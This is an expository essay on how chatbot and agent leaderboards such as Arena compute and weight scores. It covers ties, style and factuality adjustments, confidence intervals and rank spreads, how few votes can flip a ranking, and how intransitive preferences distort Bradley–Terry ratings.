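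Arena weights votes so that its choices about which models to draw don't decide the ranking. Weighting can't fully remove their influence, because no weight can supply a result for two models that never met. A model released today will never face one that Arena retired last year, so the schedule still affects which opponents count toward its score. Arena's claim that its weights keep the scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities is therefore too strong.

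### What to do with a tie

Users can also declare a tie, which the plain model doesn't allow. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so yt is ½. A tie therefore moves the two strengths closer together, since that vote's term is largest when p = ½. Predicted win rates also include half the ties. If A wins 40% of its battles with B, ties 30% and loses 30%, this counts as a win rate of 55%.

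Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge who perceives too small a difference between two options declares a tie:

P(A beats B) = γA/(γA + νγB).

B's chance of winning has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number ν is at least 1, and its logarithm is the smallest difference the judge can notice. When ν is 1, ties disappear and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

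Davidson's 1970 version instead adds a third term to the denominator:

P(A beats B) = γA/(γA + γB + ν√(γAγB)), and P(tie) = ν√(γAγB)/(γA + γB + ν√(γAγB)).

Here the odds of a win against a loss are still γA to γB, so the votes that aren't ties follow the plain Bradley–Terry model exactly. In both versions ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, but at different rates. The table shows what each version predicts when A's worth is four times B's and ν is set so that two equal models tie a third of the time.

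| Version | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's wins plus half the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% | 78% |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% | 71% |

If votes followed Davidson's version, a fit with half-wins would put A about 159 points ahead, while the strengths in Davidson's version would put it 241 points ahead. The half-win rule shrinks the gap because it counts every tie as evidence of equal strength, even though some ties are expected between unequal models.

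The order of the models is less sensitive to how ties are handled. In Davidson's version, each tie contributes a factor of √(γAγB) to the likelihood, so the exponent of a model's worth is its wins plus half its ties, the same total Arena uses. If every pair met equally often, the two methods would rank the models identically.

One value of ν for all pairs turns out to be too simple for chatbots. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied both versions to Chatbot Arena's votes and found errors above 10% on ties. A separate ν for each pair would fix this but would need so many parameters that it might fit noise. Their compromise builds the logarithm of ν for a pair from contributions by its two members:

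ηij = gi·φj + gj·φi.

The g's are short lists of numbers that the fit estimates for each model, and the φ's are fixed in advance. The formula uses a sum because, in a product, a low value for one model would reduce the pair's tie parameter too much. The new version cut the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit for wins and losses comparably. It is better than the half-win rule for predicting how often two chatbots will tie. Its benefit for ranking is less clear, since a closer fit to ties may not change the order.

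Arena counts a tie as half a win, but it uses battles that start in direct chat only if the user picks a winner, which leaves out their ties. In the Davidson example, A would take 71% of the points when ties count as half-wins and 80% of the votes when ties are left out. Mixing the two kinds of battle could therefore widen some rating gaps even if the models haven't changed.

### Separating style from strength

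Voters may prefer a long, well-formatted answer even when a shorter one is more accurate. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four covariates to the fit, for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The length covariate is

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)/(sum of the two lengths),

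where length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

If longer answers tend to win, the length coefficient is positive, and the fit attributes part of a wordy model's success to length. Suppose the coefficient were 0.5 and A's answers were usually twice as long as B's. Then z would be 1/3, and length would add 0.17 to A's log-odds, or about 29 points. If A led B by 30 points in the plain fit, almost none of that lead would remain after adjusting for length.

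When Li and colleagues applied style control in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

A style-controlled strength describes a hypothetical contest in which both answers have the same length and formatting. Predicting how people would vote on the answers the models actually write requires adding the style term back in.

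One argument for the adjustment is that length and formatting are easy to change. A developer can make a chatbot write more headings without making it any more capable, and a user who wants short answers can ask for them. Someone choosing a model to solve problems inside other software, where nobody reads the formatting, has good reason to want a ranking that adjusts for style. Another argument is that polish may hide mistakes from voters who can't check the content.

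But people who read a chatbot's answers themselves may rightly care how clearly it writes. Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because effective communication is essential in chat. A list, for example, can make instructions easier to follow. If one model uses lists where they help and another doesn't, the first is better partly for that reason, and style control removes some of that advantage from the scores.

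The estimate of the style effect is also uncertain. Because the fit already gives each model its own strength, the length coefficient depends largely on whether a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is relatively longer. This may happen because voters like length, or because the model had more to say on those prompts. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If the coefficient includes some of that benefit, style control penalises models for useful explanations. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Any style feature missing from the list, such as a flattering tone, still counts as part of a model's strength.

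In August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry fit the default for its Search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Which score is more useful depends on the question. The plain score is the better guide to which chatbots people enjoy using, while the style-controlled score is a better, though imperfect, guide to how chatbots compare when presentation is equal.

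### Position and earlier turns

Arena found two further biases in the battles that start in direct chat, and added a covariate for each in May 2026. The first is a preference for the model on the left, which Arena calls Model A. The second is an advantage for a model from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. The log-odds of a vote for A in such a battle can be written as

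θA − θB + β·z + b + c(sA − sB),

where β·z is the style term, b is the advantage of the left side, and c is the advantage of a shared organisation. The indicator sA is 1 if A comes from the organisation that wrote the earlier turns and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for sB. Arena applies both corrections to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

If models appear equally often on each side, a preference for the left favours none of them in the long run, though it makes the gaps between them look slightly smaller. The second bias can change the order of the models because users choose which model to talk to in direct chat. Popular models therefore generate more of the earlier turns, and their organisations would receive more of the advantage.

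Correcting for position is uncontroversial because an answer's place on the screen has no bearing on its quality. The organisation term is closer to style control because it may remove a real preference. Some of the advantage may come from users who chose a company's model because they like how its models write. Removing it from a general leaderboard is still reasonable, since a newcomer's score shouldn't depend on how many people already use its competitors' models.

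### Adding a check on facts

Since 14 July 2026 users have been able to switch on a factuality adjustment on the Text and Search leaderboards. Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. If qA and qB are the average probabilities for the two answers, A's result in a "factuality battle" is

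σ((qA − qB)/τ).

The result is a number between 0 and 1, so a larger gap in accuracy counts as a more decisive win. Arena sets the constant τ so that these results vary as much as human votes do.

Arena then fits one strength per model to both kinds of result. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses (negative log-likelihoods), plus a small ridge penalty:

(1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factuality.

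The default weight on the factuality score, w, is 25%. If A and B are the only models, and A gets 60% of the human votes but only 40% of the factuality score, A's combined share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. A's lead over B falls from 70 points to 35.

If only one answer contains checkable claims, the factuality battle is a tie when those claims are mostly true, and that answer loses when they are mostly false. If neither answer contains any, only the human vote counts. A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by making no checkable claims, so Arena relies on human voters to penalise evasive answers for being unhelpful.

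For the launch, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. About 87% of the claims in text battles were true. As the weight on factuality increased, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed flat, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed flat. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, which suggests that the check measures something that votes largely don't.

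Style control tries to remove the influence of features that might hide errors, whereas the factuality adjustment checks for the errors themselves. This addresses the worry about polished mistakes more directly, but Arena has to decide how much weight to give accuracy. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends a 25% weight as enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. It also concedes that the checks are more pedantic than most people, so a detailed answer that is 90% true can lose to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. The adjusted score no longer predicts votes, because a quarter of its target does not come from voters.

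### Agent Arena: effects instead of strengths

Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched on 4 June 2026, doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. Each session on Agent Arena uses a randomly chosen orchestrator, which is the main model that decides which tools to call. The user works with only that agent.

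Arena (2026) explains that an agent session is one long thread, sometimes with hundreds of turns, whereas a battle shows two answers side by side. Besides an explicit vote, a session contains many signs of success and failure, such as users praising or correcting the work and commands running or failing. Arena also wanted to separate the orchestrator's contribution from those of the tools and the surrounding software.

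The last reason alone would not have ruled out Bradley–Terry, because Arena had already described an extended version in which an agent's strength is the sum of the strengths of its parts. An earlier project called Agent Arena used this version to rank models, tools and frameworks together. But it still needs someone to compare two agents on the same task, which is demanding when each attempt may take hours.

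The new method estimates treatment effects, as a medical trial does. For a given signal, let Y be the outcome of a session. The effect of model m is

E[Y | m] − the average of E[Y | m′] over all models m′,

where E[Y | m] is the expected outcome when m is the orchestrator. Random assignment is what allows a causal reading. Without it, a model that users picked for hard tasks would look worse than it is. With it, every model should get a similar mix of tasks and users, so a difference in average outcomes reflects the model. If Arena also randomises tools or other parts independently, it can estimate their effects in the same way. Recent sessions get more weight, to allow for changes over time.

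In mid-August, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 12.19% above the average model and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.86% above it. The headline score originally combined five signals. By November it combined four, weighted equally: whether users confirm that a task is complete, whether praise outnumbers complaints, how well the agent responds to corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line.

The signals have been hard to define. The first command-line score counted how many attempts an agent needed to recover after an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. The first score for corrections had a similar flaw, since a model that made more mistakes had more chances to fix them. Both scores measured only what happened after a mistake, and random assignment doesn't make those moments comparable, because each model makes different mistakes. Arena changed the definitions in September and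 October 2026 to cover every turn it can judge and every command. A smaller departure from random assignment remains, because Arena may switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail.

Treatment effects don't assume that one number per model can predict every pairing, but like strengths, they are relative to a pool of models. The agent rankings have also moved to a scale that looks like the chatbot one. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On the text leaderboard, a 107-point lead would mean winning about 65% of votes. The agent lead shouldn't be read that way, because nobody votes between two agents on Agent Arena.

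## How certain the scores and ranks are

Arena publishes each score with a margin, such as 1,520 ±5. The margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. If the method's assumptions held, intervals calculated this way would contain the true score in 95% of repeated samples. The true score is the one Arena would get from unlimited votes of the same kind.

### From votes to a margin

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and n people vote between them with no ties. A's share of the votes varies around one half with a standard error (typical random error) of √(½ × ½/n) = 1/(2√n). After 10,000 votes, that is half a percentage point.

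The logistic curve has a slope of one quarter at 50%, so an error in the win share becomes an error four times as large in the log-odds. The standard error of θA − θB is therefore 2/√n. One unit of θ equals 173.7 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the margin is

1.96 × 173.7 × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n points.

A margin of ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes, ±5 takes about 18,500, and ±2 takes about 116,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Even 116,000 votes would fail to establish a true lead of 2 points about half the time, because the estimated lead would fall below 2 and the interval would include zero.

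Uneven contests are less informative. If A wins with probability p, the standard error of the log-odds after n votes is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is 50%. When the favourite wins 91% of the time, it takes about three times as many votes to reach the same precision as in an even contest.

The formula closely matches published margins when a model has few votes. On one of Arena's smaller leaderboards, a model with 605 votes has a margin of ±25 and a model with 2,927 votes has ±12, while the formula gives ±28 and ±13. As votes increase, the published margins shrink more slowly than the formula predicts. On the main text leaderboard in mid-November 2026, Arena gave a model with 132,181 votes a margin of ±3, while the formula gives ±1.9.

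### Indirect evidence

Most of the evidence about how two models on a leaderboard compare comes from their battles with other models. Suppose A and B have never been compared directly, but each has 1,000 votes from battles with C, and all three are equally strong. A's estimated lead over B is its lead over C minus B's lead over C. The variances (squared standard errors) of those two leads add up, so the 2,000 votes give only as much precision as 500 direct votes. If A and B also have 1,000 direct votes, the combined precision equals that of 1,500 direct votes, and the margin of error falls from ±22 with the direct votes alone to ±18.

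The information matrix extends this reasoning to any schedule. Its entries are

Iii = Σj nij pij(1 − pij) and Iij = −nij pij(1 − pij),

where nij is the number of battles between i and j, and pij is i's chance of winning each one. After a convention fixes the arbitrary constant in the strengths, inverting the matrix gives the variance of every strength and the correlations between their errors.

The same matrix describes an electrical network in which each pair of compared models is a wire with conductance nij pij(1 − pij). The variance of the difference between two strengths equals the electrical resistance between the two models. This resistance is high when only a long chain of battles links them, and lower when several chains do. If only a few battles connect two groups of models, the gap between the groups stays uncertain however many votes there are within each group.

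On a large leaderboard, two models usually share many well-measured opponents. If each model has N votes against opponents of about its own strength, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 963/√N. A margin of ±5 takes about 37,000 votes for each model.

Choosing pairs by how uncertain their win rates are saves a larger share of votes when estimating win rates than when estimating strengths. In 2024, LMSYS simulated a rule that favours the pairs whose win rates are least certain. To estimate all the pairwise win rates to a given precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes, compared with 6,800 for random pairs. To estimate the strengths, it needed 16,400 votes, compared with 17,200 for random pairs. The estimate of each strength uses votes from the whole network, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote.

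Arena's extra weight on rare pairs probably helps explain why its margins shrink slowly. Suppose a model has met ten equally strong opponents of known strength, nine of them 1,000 times each and one only 10 times. In the unweighted fit, its 9,010 votes give a margin of ±7. If each opponent counts equally, the 10 votes from the rare pair make up a tenth of the evidence, and the margin grows to ±22. The example is extreme, but it shows why extra votes on common pairs do little to narrow a weighted score's margin.

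### Three ways to compute an interval

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the scores is to invert the information matrix. This is a closed formula, so it needs only one fit, but it assumes that the votes are independent and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

The bootstrap uses the data to imitate repeated sampling. A computer draws votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It refits the Bradley–Terry model, repeats the process hundreds of times, and measures how much each score varies. This requires no formula for the variance, but the refitting takes time. A random draw can also leave a newly added chatbot with no losses, and then its score has no finite estimate.

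The third method is a closed formula that also measures how much the votes actually scatter. Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator because of its shape:

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹.

H is the weighted version of the information matrix. G sums the squared influence of each vote, which depends on how far the result yt was from its predicted probability pt. If every vote has a weight of 1 and the model is correct, G approximately equals H, and the formula reduces to the first method.

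A weighted fit needs the sandwich or the bootstrap. Doubling every weight changes neither the estimates nor their true uncertainty. But it doubles H, so the first method would give half the variance. In the sandwich, G becomes four times as large, which cancels the effect of doubling H.

Ties also affect the methods differently. When two equal models tie, the half-win is exactly what the fit predicts, so the vote adds to H but not to G. If a share t of the votes are ties, counting them rather than leaving them out should therefore multiply the margin by 1 − t under the sandwich formula and by √(1 − t) under the simple formula.

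A rough check against Arena's published figures suggests that Arena uses some form of the sandwich formula. In the version of its text leaderboard that excludes ties, Gemini 4 Argon has a margin of ±7 and Meta's Muse Wonder has ±8. Ties make up 24% of Argon's votes and 26% of Muse Wonder's. From these figures, the sandwich formula predicts margins of 5.3 and 5.9 for the version that includes ties, and the simple formula predicts 6.1 and 6.9. The published margins for that version are ±5 and ±6.

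In 2024, LMSYS compared the bootstrap and sandwich methods for computing confidence intervals and preferred the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In simulations, the intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations tested the calculation, not whether real voters fit the model. The FastChat code used the bootstrap, which LMArena replaced with a closed formula in Arena-Rank. This contributed to a more than thirtyfold speedup.

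LMSYS also chose the sandwich estimator because it remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, the interval describes the best-fitting strength for the mix of battles in the data. A narrow interval doesn't mean that the predicted win rate for a given pair is accurate. The usual intervals also don't account for correlated votes from one user, developers who publish only their best result, or rankings that differ from one kind of prompt to another.

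### Scores and differences

One model's lead over another can be statistically clear even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one model has 1,508 points and another has 1,500, each with a margin of ±5. The intervals overlap between 1,503 and 1,505. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1, so the lead is 8 ± 7.1, which excludes zero. The margin is less than 10, the sum of the two margins, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

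In IT之家's figures for 16–22 November 2026, for example, Argon had 1,520 ±5 and Muse Wonder had 1,511 ±6. Their intervals overlap, but the difference is 9 ±7.8, which is larger than its margin. The bulletin's rule that gaps within the margin count as ties therefore works only if readers use the margin on the difference.

Treating two models' score errors as independent is reasonable in a large, well-connected pool but can be badly wrong in a small one. If A and B are the only models and their strengths must sum to zero, any error that raises A's score lowers B's by the same amount. After n votes, each score has a margin of 340/√n. Combining these margins as if the errors were independent gives 481/√n for the difference between the scores, but the correct margin is 681/√n. A leaderboard could avoid this problem by publishing intervals for score differences, calculated from the full covariance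 matrix.

By this standard, the top of the text leaderboard is unsettled. In early September, Claude Fable 5 led by 2 ±6.4 points, based on the margins IT之家 reported. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon's margin was ±10 from 4,262 votes and Argon's was ±5 from 27,193, according to IT之家. Carbon's lead was 7 ±11.2 points, which is consistent with Carbon winning between 49.4% and 52.6% of its battles with Argon. If every gap was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the leader was really ahead was about 73% in September and 89% in November. Carbon and Argon had the same scores in IT之家's list a week later.

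If Carbon's lead stayed at 7 points and Argon's margin at ±5, Carbon's margin would have to fall below ±4.9 for the interval to exclude zero. By the formula above, that would take about 19,000 votes, more than four times as many as Carbon had.

The highest score also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first when its error is positive. If ten models are equally good and each score has a margin of ±5, the model in first place will, on average, score about 4 points above its true value and 8 points above the model in last place. In the November list, the six models from fifth to tenth place, all made by Anthropic, scored between 1,501 and 1,506. The scores of six equal models with margins of ±5 would typically spread over 6 or 7 points, so chance alone could produce an order like this.

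### Rank spreads

A rank is harder to pin down than a score because it depends on every model's score at once. LMSYS's 2024 method gave each model the best rank that the intervals allowed, so several models could share first place. The leaderboard now sorts models by score, gives each one its own rank, and adds a rank spread. Arena defines the two ends of the spread for a model M as

best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit;

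worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit.

M's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is for the opposite case. The table shows some of Arena's figures from mid-November, just after Carbon entered the list in first place, as IT之家 reported.

| Model | Position | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
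|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 3 | 1,511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 1,507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 1,487 ±4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 1,485 ±10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Rank spreads are wide where many models have similar scores. Kimi K3 has a narrower margin than Carbon but a much wider rank spread, because dozens of models score within a few points of it. More votes narrow the spread, as the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows, but a model with 41,402 votes still has 22 possible ranks.

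If every interval contains its model's true score, every rank spread contains the true rank, because when two intervals don't overlap, the model with the higher interval must then be better. But a 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time. With 427 models, about 21 intervals would miss on average, so the intervals almost never all contain the true scores. Many misses are small and leave the true ranks inside their spreads, but the column of rank spreads doesn't give 95% confidence in all the ranks together.

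The intervals must be wider if all of them are to contain the true scores at once with 95% confidence. LMSYS noted in 2024 that calculating ranks technically requires this correction, but the corrected intervals were so cautious that it published uncorrected ones as well. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the 5% error rate among all the models. For 427 models, it would widen a margin of ±5 to about ±10, and the rank spreads would also grow.

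For any one pair, however, checking whether the intervals overlap is a stricter test than necessary. Two equally strong models with independent errors and equal margins would have intervals that don't overlap only about 0.6% of the time, well below the usual 5%. Rank spreads are therefore too cautious for comparing two models, although they provide too weak a guarantee for the whole list.

Arena also describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a clear difference. In the table, Argon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10) count as tied because both could rank third, even though Argon's score interval starts at 1,517 and Opus 5.5's ends at 1,513. Argon could be third if Carbon and Muse Wonder were ahead of it, and Opus 5.5 could be third if Muse Wonder were behind it, but Opus 5.5 would be behind Argon in both cases.

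### Removing the most influential votes

Confidence intervals describe how scores would vary with a different sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead asked how few votes they would have to remove from a given sample to change the top model.

They could not try every combination, because their Chatbot Arena dataset had 57,477 votes, which form about 1.65 billion pairs, and each pair would need a new fit. Instead, they estimated each vote's influence from a single fit. The wins equation shows roughly how this works. Suppose A lost a battle that it had probability p of winning under the model. Removing that battle leaves A's wins unchanged but lowers its expected wins by p, so A's strength has to rise by about p/IAA to make the two equal again, where IAA is A's entry in the information matrix. Removing a win lowers A's strength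 by about (1 − p)/IAA. In both cases, the more surprising the result was, the more removing it changes A's strength.

To test whether the top five are stable, for example, the method compares models inside the top five with models outside it, starting with the closest pair. To reverse a pair, it removes the votes with the largest estimated effect on the gap between the two models, then refits the Bradley–Terry model. The refit confirms every reversal that Huang and colleagues report, but the search can miss others because some votes have a large effect only when removed together.

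Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt asked how to make Python classes that pip could install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. The votes may have been careless, but removing only these two would be unfair, because even a model that wins 95% of its battles against weak opponents loses some, and its rivals have losses like these too.

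The same test gave very different results on other datasets:

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
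| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. This may help, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the datasets also differ in their number of models. MT-bench has only six, so an average model takes part in a third of the votes. The Chatbot Arena dataset has 64, and an average model takes part in about 3%. Most of its votes therefore involve neither of the top two models, which makes any removal look smaller as a share of the total. As a share of an average model's votes, the removals were 0.1% for Chatbot Arena and 8% for MT-bench. This difference is still large, but it is a tenth of the one in the table.

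How easily the top rank changes also depends on the size of the lead. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile, even though it involved no annotators. When Huang and colleagues excluded the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

One of their checks lets us estimate how close the original contest was. In each of 100 trials, they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the leader stayed first in 77. Removing 1% at random typically shifts an estimate by a tenth of its standard error, so for the order to survive 77% of the time, the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The chance that the leader was truly the stronger model was then only about 53%. The two votes therefore reversed an order that was already almost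 as likely to be wrong as right, and a confidence interval for the difference would have shown that uncertainty.

Targeted removal can also reverse differences that are statistically clear. If A wins 50.5% of one million direct votes, its lead is ten standard errors from zero. Removing 10,000 of A's wins, or 1% of the votes, produces a tie. With 100 million votes, the standard error would be ten times smaller, but the share would still be 1%, because it depends on the size of the lead and not on the number of votes. Removing Carbon wins equal to 2% of its direct votes with Argon would erase Carbon's 7-point lead.

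Huang and colleagues argue that the fragility doesn't come merely from ignoring uncertainty, because they also found it in ranks based on bootstrap intervals. Removing 29 Chatbot Arena votes changed which models shared first place. But a model shares first place only if its interval overlaps the leader's, so a slight shift in an interval can add or remove a model. The result is a good reason not to treat overlap as a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that the intervals are wrong.

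The method is more useful as an audit. It identifies the votes that a ranking depends on, so the organisers can check whether those votes came from real users. Unlike the usual intervals, it doesn't assume that votes are independent. Worst-case removal also gives some idea of what a manipulator could achieve, since a manipulator doesn't choose votes at random.

### Adding votes, flipping votes and removing models

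*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method from removing votes to adding and reversing them. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing five, adding nine or reversing three was enough to change the top model. Reversing a vote is like removing it and adding the opposite one, so it has about twice the effect of removing it.

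Their counts don't always match the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues needed only two removals on the Chatbot Arena votes, and the difference was much larger on Webdev Arena, with 18 removals against 179. Both searches are approximate, so smaller counts may be possible. The counts also depend on details such as how ties are treated, so they are a poor basis for precise comparisons between leaderboards.

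Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole interval had to end up above the other's. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the scores alone. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from two to 19. That is still a tiny share of the total, so anyone who can choose which votes count can create an apparently significant difference.

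The ranking as a whole was much more stable than individual models' positions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured its stability with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order as before minus the share in the opposite order. Thirty targeted reversals lowered τ from 1 to about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Thirty targeted removals changed the order of about six pairs. The researchers describe the leaderboard as fragile by this measure too, but with so few pairs changing order, it probably still separates strong models from weak ones reliably.

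The same calculations can help organisers choose which comparisons to collect. Adding 25 well-chosen comparisons to the Chatbot Arena votes reduced the sum of the models' estimated variances by about 1%, although it increased the number of votes by only 0.04%. Adding random comparisons slightly raised the sum.

Removing a whole model had broader effects. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and all its votes, which made up 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena data, and 28 other models changed rank. One moved ten positions, and five top-ten memberships changed. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was in the comparison graph, because removing a well-connected model also removes indirect evidence about all its opponents. Arena avoids this disturbance by keeping retired models' battles in its fit.

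## Transitivity and what happens when it fails

Even with unlimited votes, one strength per competitor can describe the results only if the win rates of different pairs are consistent with each other in a particular way. Statisticians call this property transitivity.

### From a clear order to an exact rule

When pAB, the chance that A beats B, and pBC are both at least one half, stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for pAC. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists three versions of this condition, from least to most strict. Weak stochastic transitivity requires pAC to be at least one half. The moderate version requires it to be at least the smaller of pAB and pBC, and the strong version requires it to be at least the larger.

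The Bradley–Terry model needs more than any of these. Its odds multiply, which is equivalent to

pAB · pBC · pCA = pAC · pCB · pBA.

Hamilton and colleagues trace the name "product rule" for this equation to Luce and Suppes. The table shows what each condition requires if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
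| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Product rule | exactly 77.8% |

A rate of 55% would satisfy only the weak condition, and 75% would satisfy every condition except the product rule. Thurstone's model always satisfies strong transitivity but departs slightly from the product rule.

The weak condition alone lets us rank the competitors, perhaps with ties, so that nobody loses more than half of their contests to anyone ranked lower. The Bradley–Terry fit can still get that order wrong, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows with an example. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority results give the order A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails because A beats C less often than B does. If all pairs meet equally often, the fit puts B about 21 points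 ahead of A.

The reversal occurs because B wins 64% of its contests overall and A wins 60%. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. B is the better choice for someone who wants the model that wins most often against the field, and A is better for someone who wants a model that no rival beats.

### A cycle and its schedule

Now suppose the results form a cycle in which A beats B 6–3, B beats C 6–3, and C beats A 6–3. Each competitor has 9 wins from 18 games, so the fitted model gives all three the same strength. It predicts a 50% chance of winning for each competitor in every pair, but one competitor in each pair won 67% of the games.

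Next, let A and B meet ten times as often, with the same win rate, so that A beats B 60–30. A now has 63 wins from 99 games, B has 36 from 99, and C still has 9 from 18. C's expected wins equal its actual wins only if C lies exactly halfway between the other two. The equation for A then becomes

63 = 90σ(d) + 9σ(d/2),

where d is A's lead over B. The solution is d = 0.59, or about 102 points. The fit now predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although A lost two thirds of those games.

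Adding the extra games to a different pair changes the winner:

| Pair with 90 games | First | 51 points behind | 102 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All equal | – | – |
| A and B | A | C | B |
| B and C | B | A | C |
| C and A | C | B | A |

Every pairwise win probability is the same in each row, so the schedule alone determines the ranking. Collecting more votes on the same schedule would only narrow the intervals around these scores. Xing proves more generally that when contests are close to even, the fit approaches a weighted average of the pairwise log-odds, with weights set by how often each pair meets.

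Giving every pair equal weight, as Arena's reweighting does, restores the three-way tie in all four rows. The predicted win rates are still wrong, because equal strengths predict 50% for every pair. If A and C had never met, no weighting would restore the tie, and the fit would put A 120 points ahead of B and 240 points ahead of C, even though C would beat A. The ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose D joins, loses to A 6–3, and wins half its games against each of B and C. A then leads B and C by about 29 points, even with equal weights.

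### Cycles in people's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce cycles deliberately. Students chose between two gambles at a time from a series of five, running from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step along the series lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1/24. Cards showed each chance as a sector of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, and the better chance when they were far apart.

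One student chose each gamble over the next in the series 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. Under the product rule, the four preferences between neighbours imply odds of about 385 to one that the student would choose the first gamble over the last.

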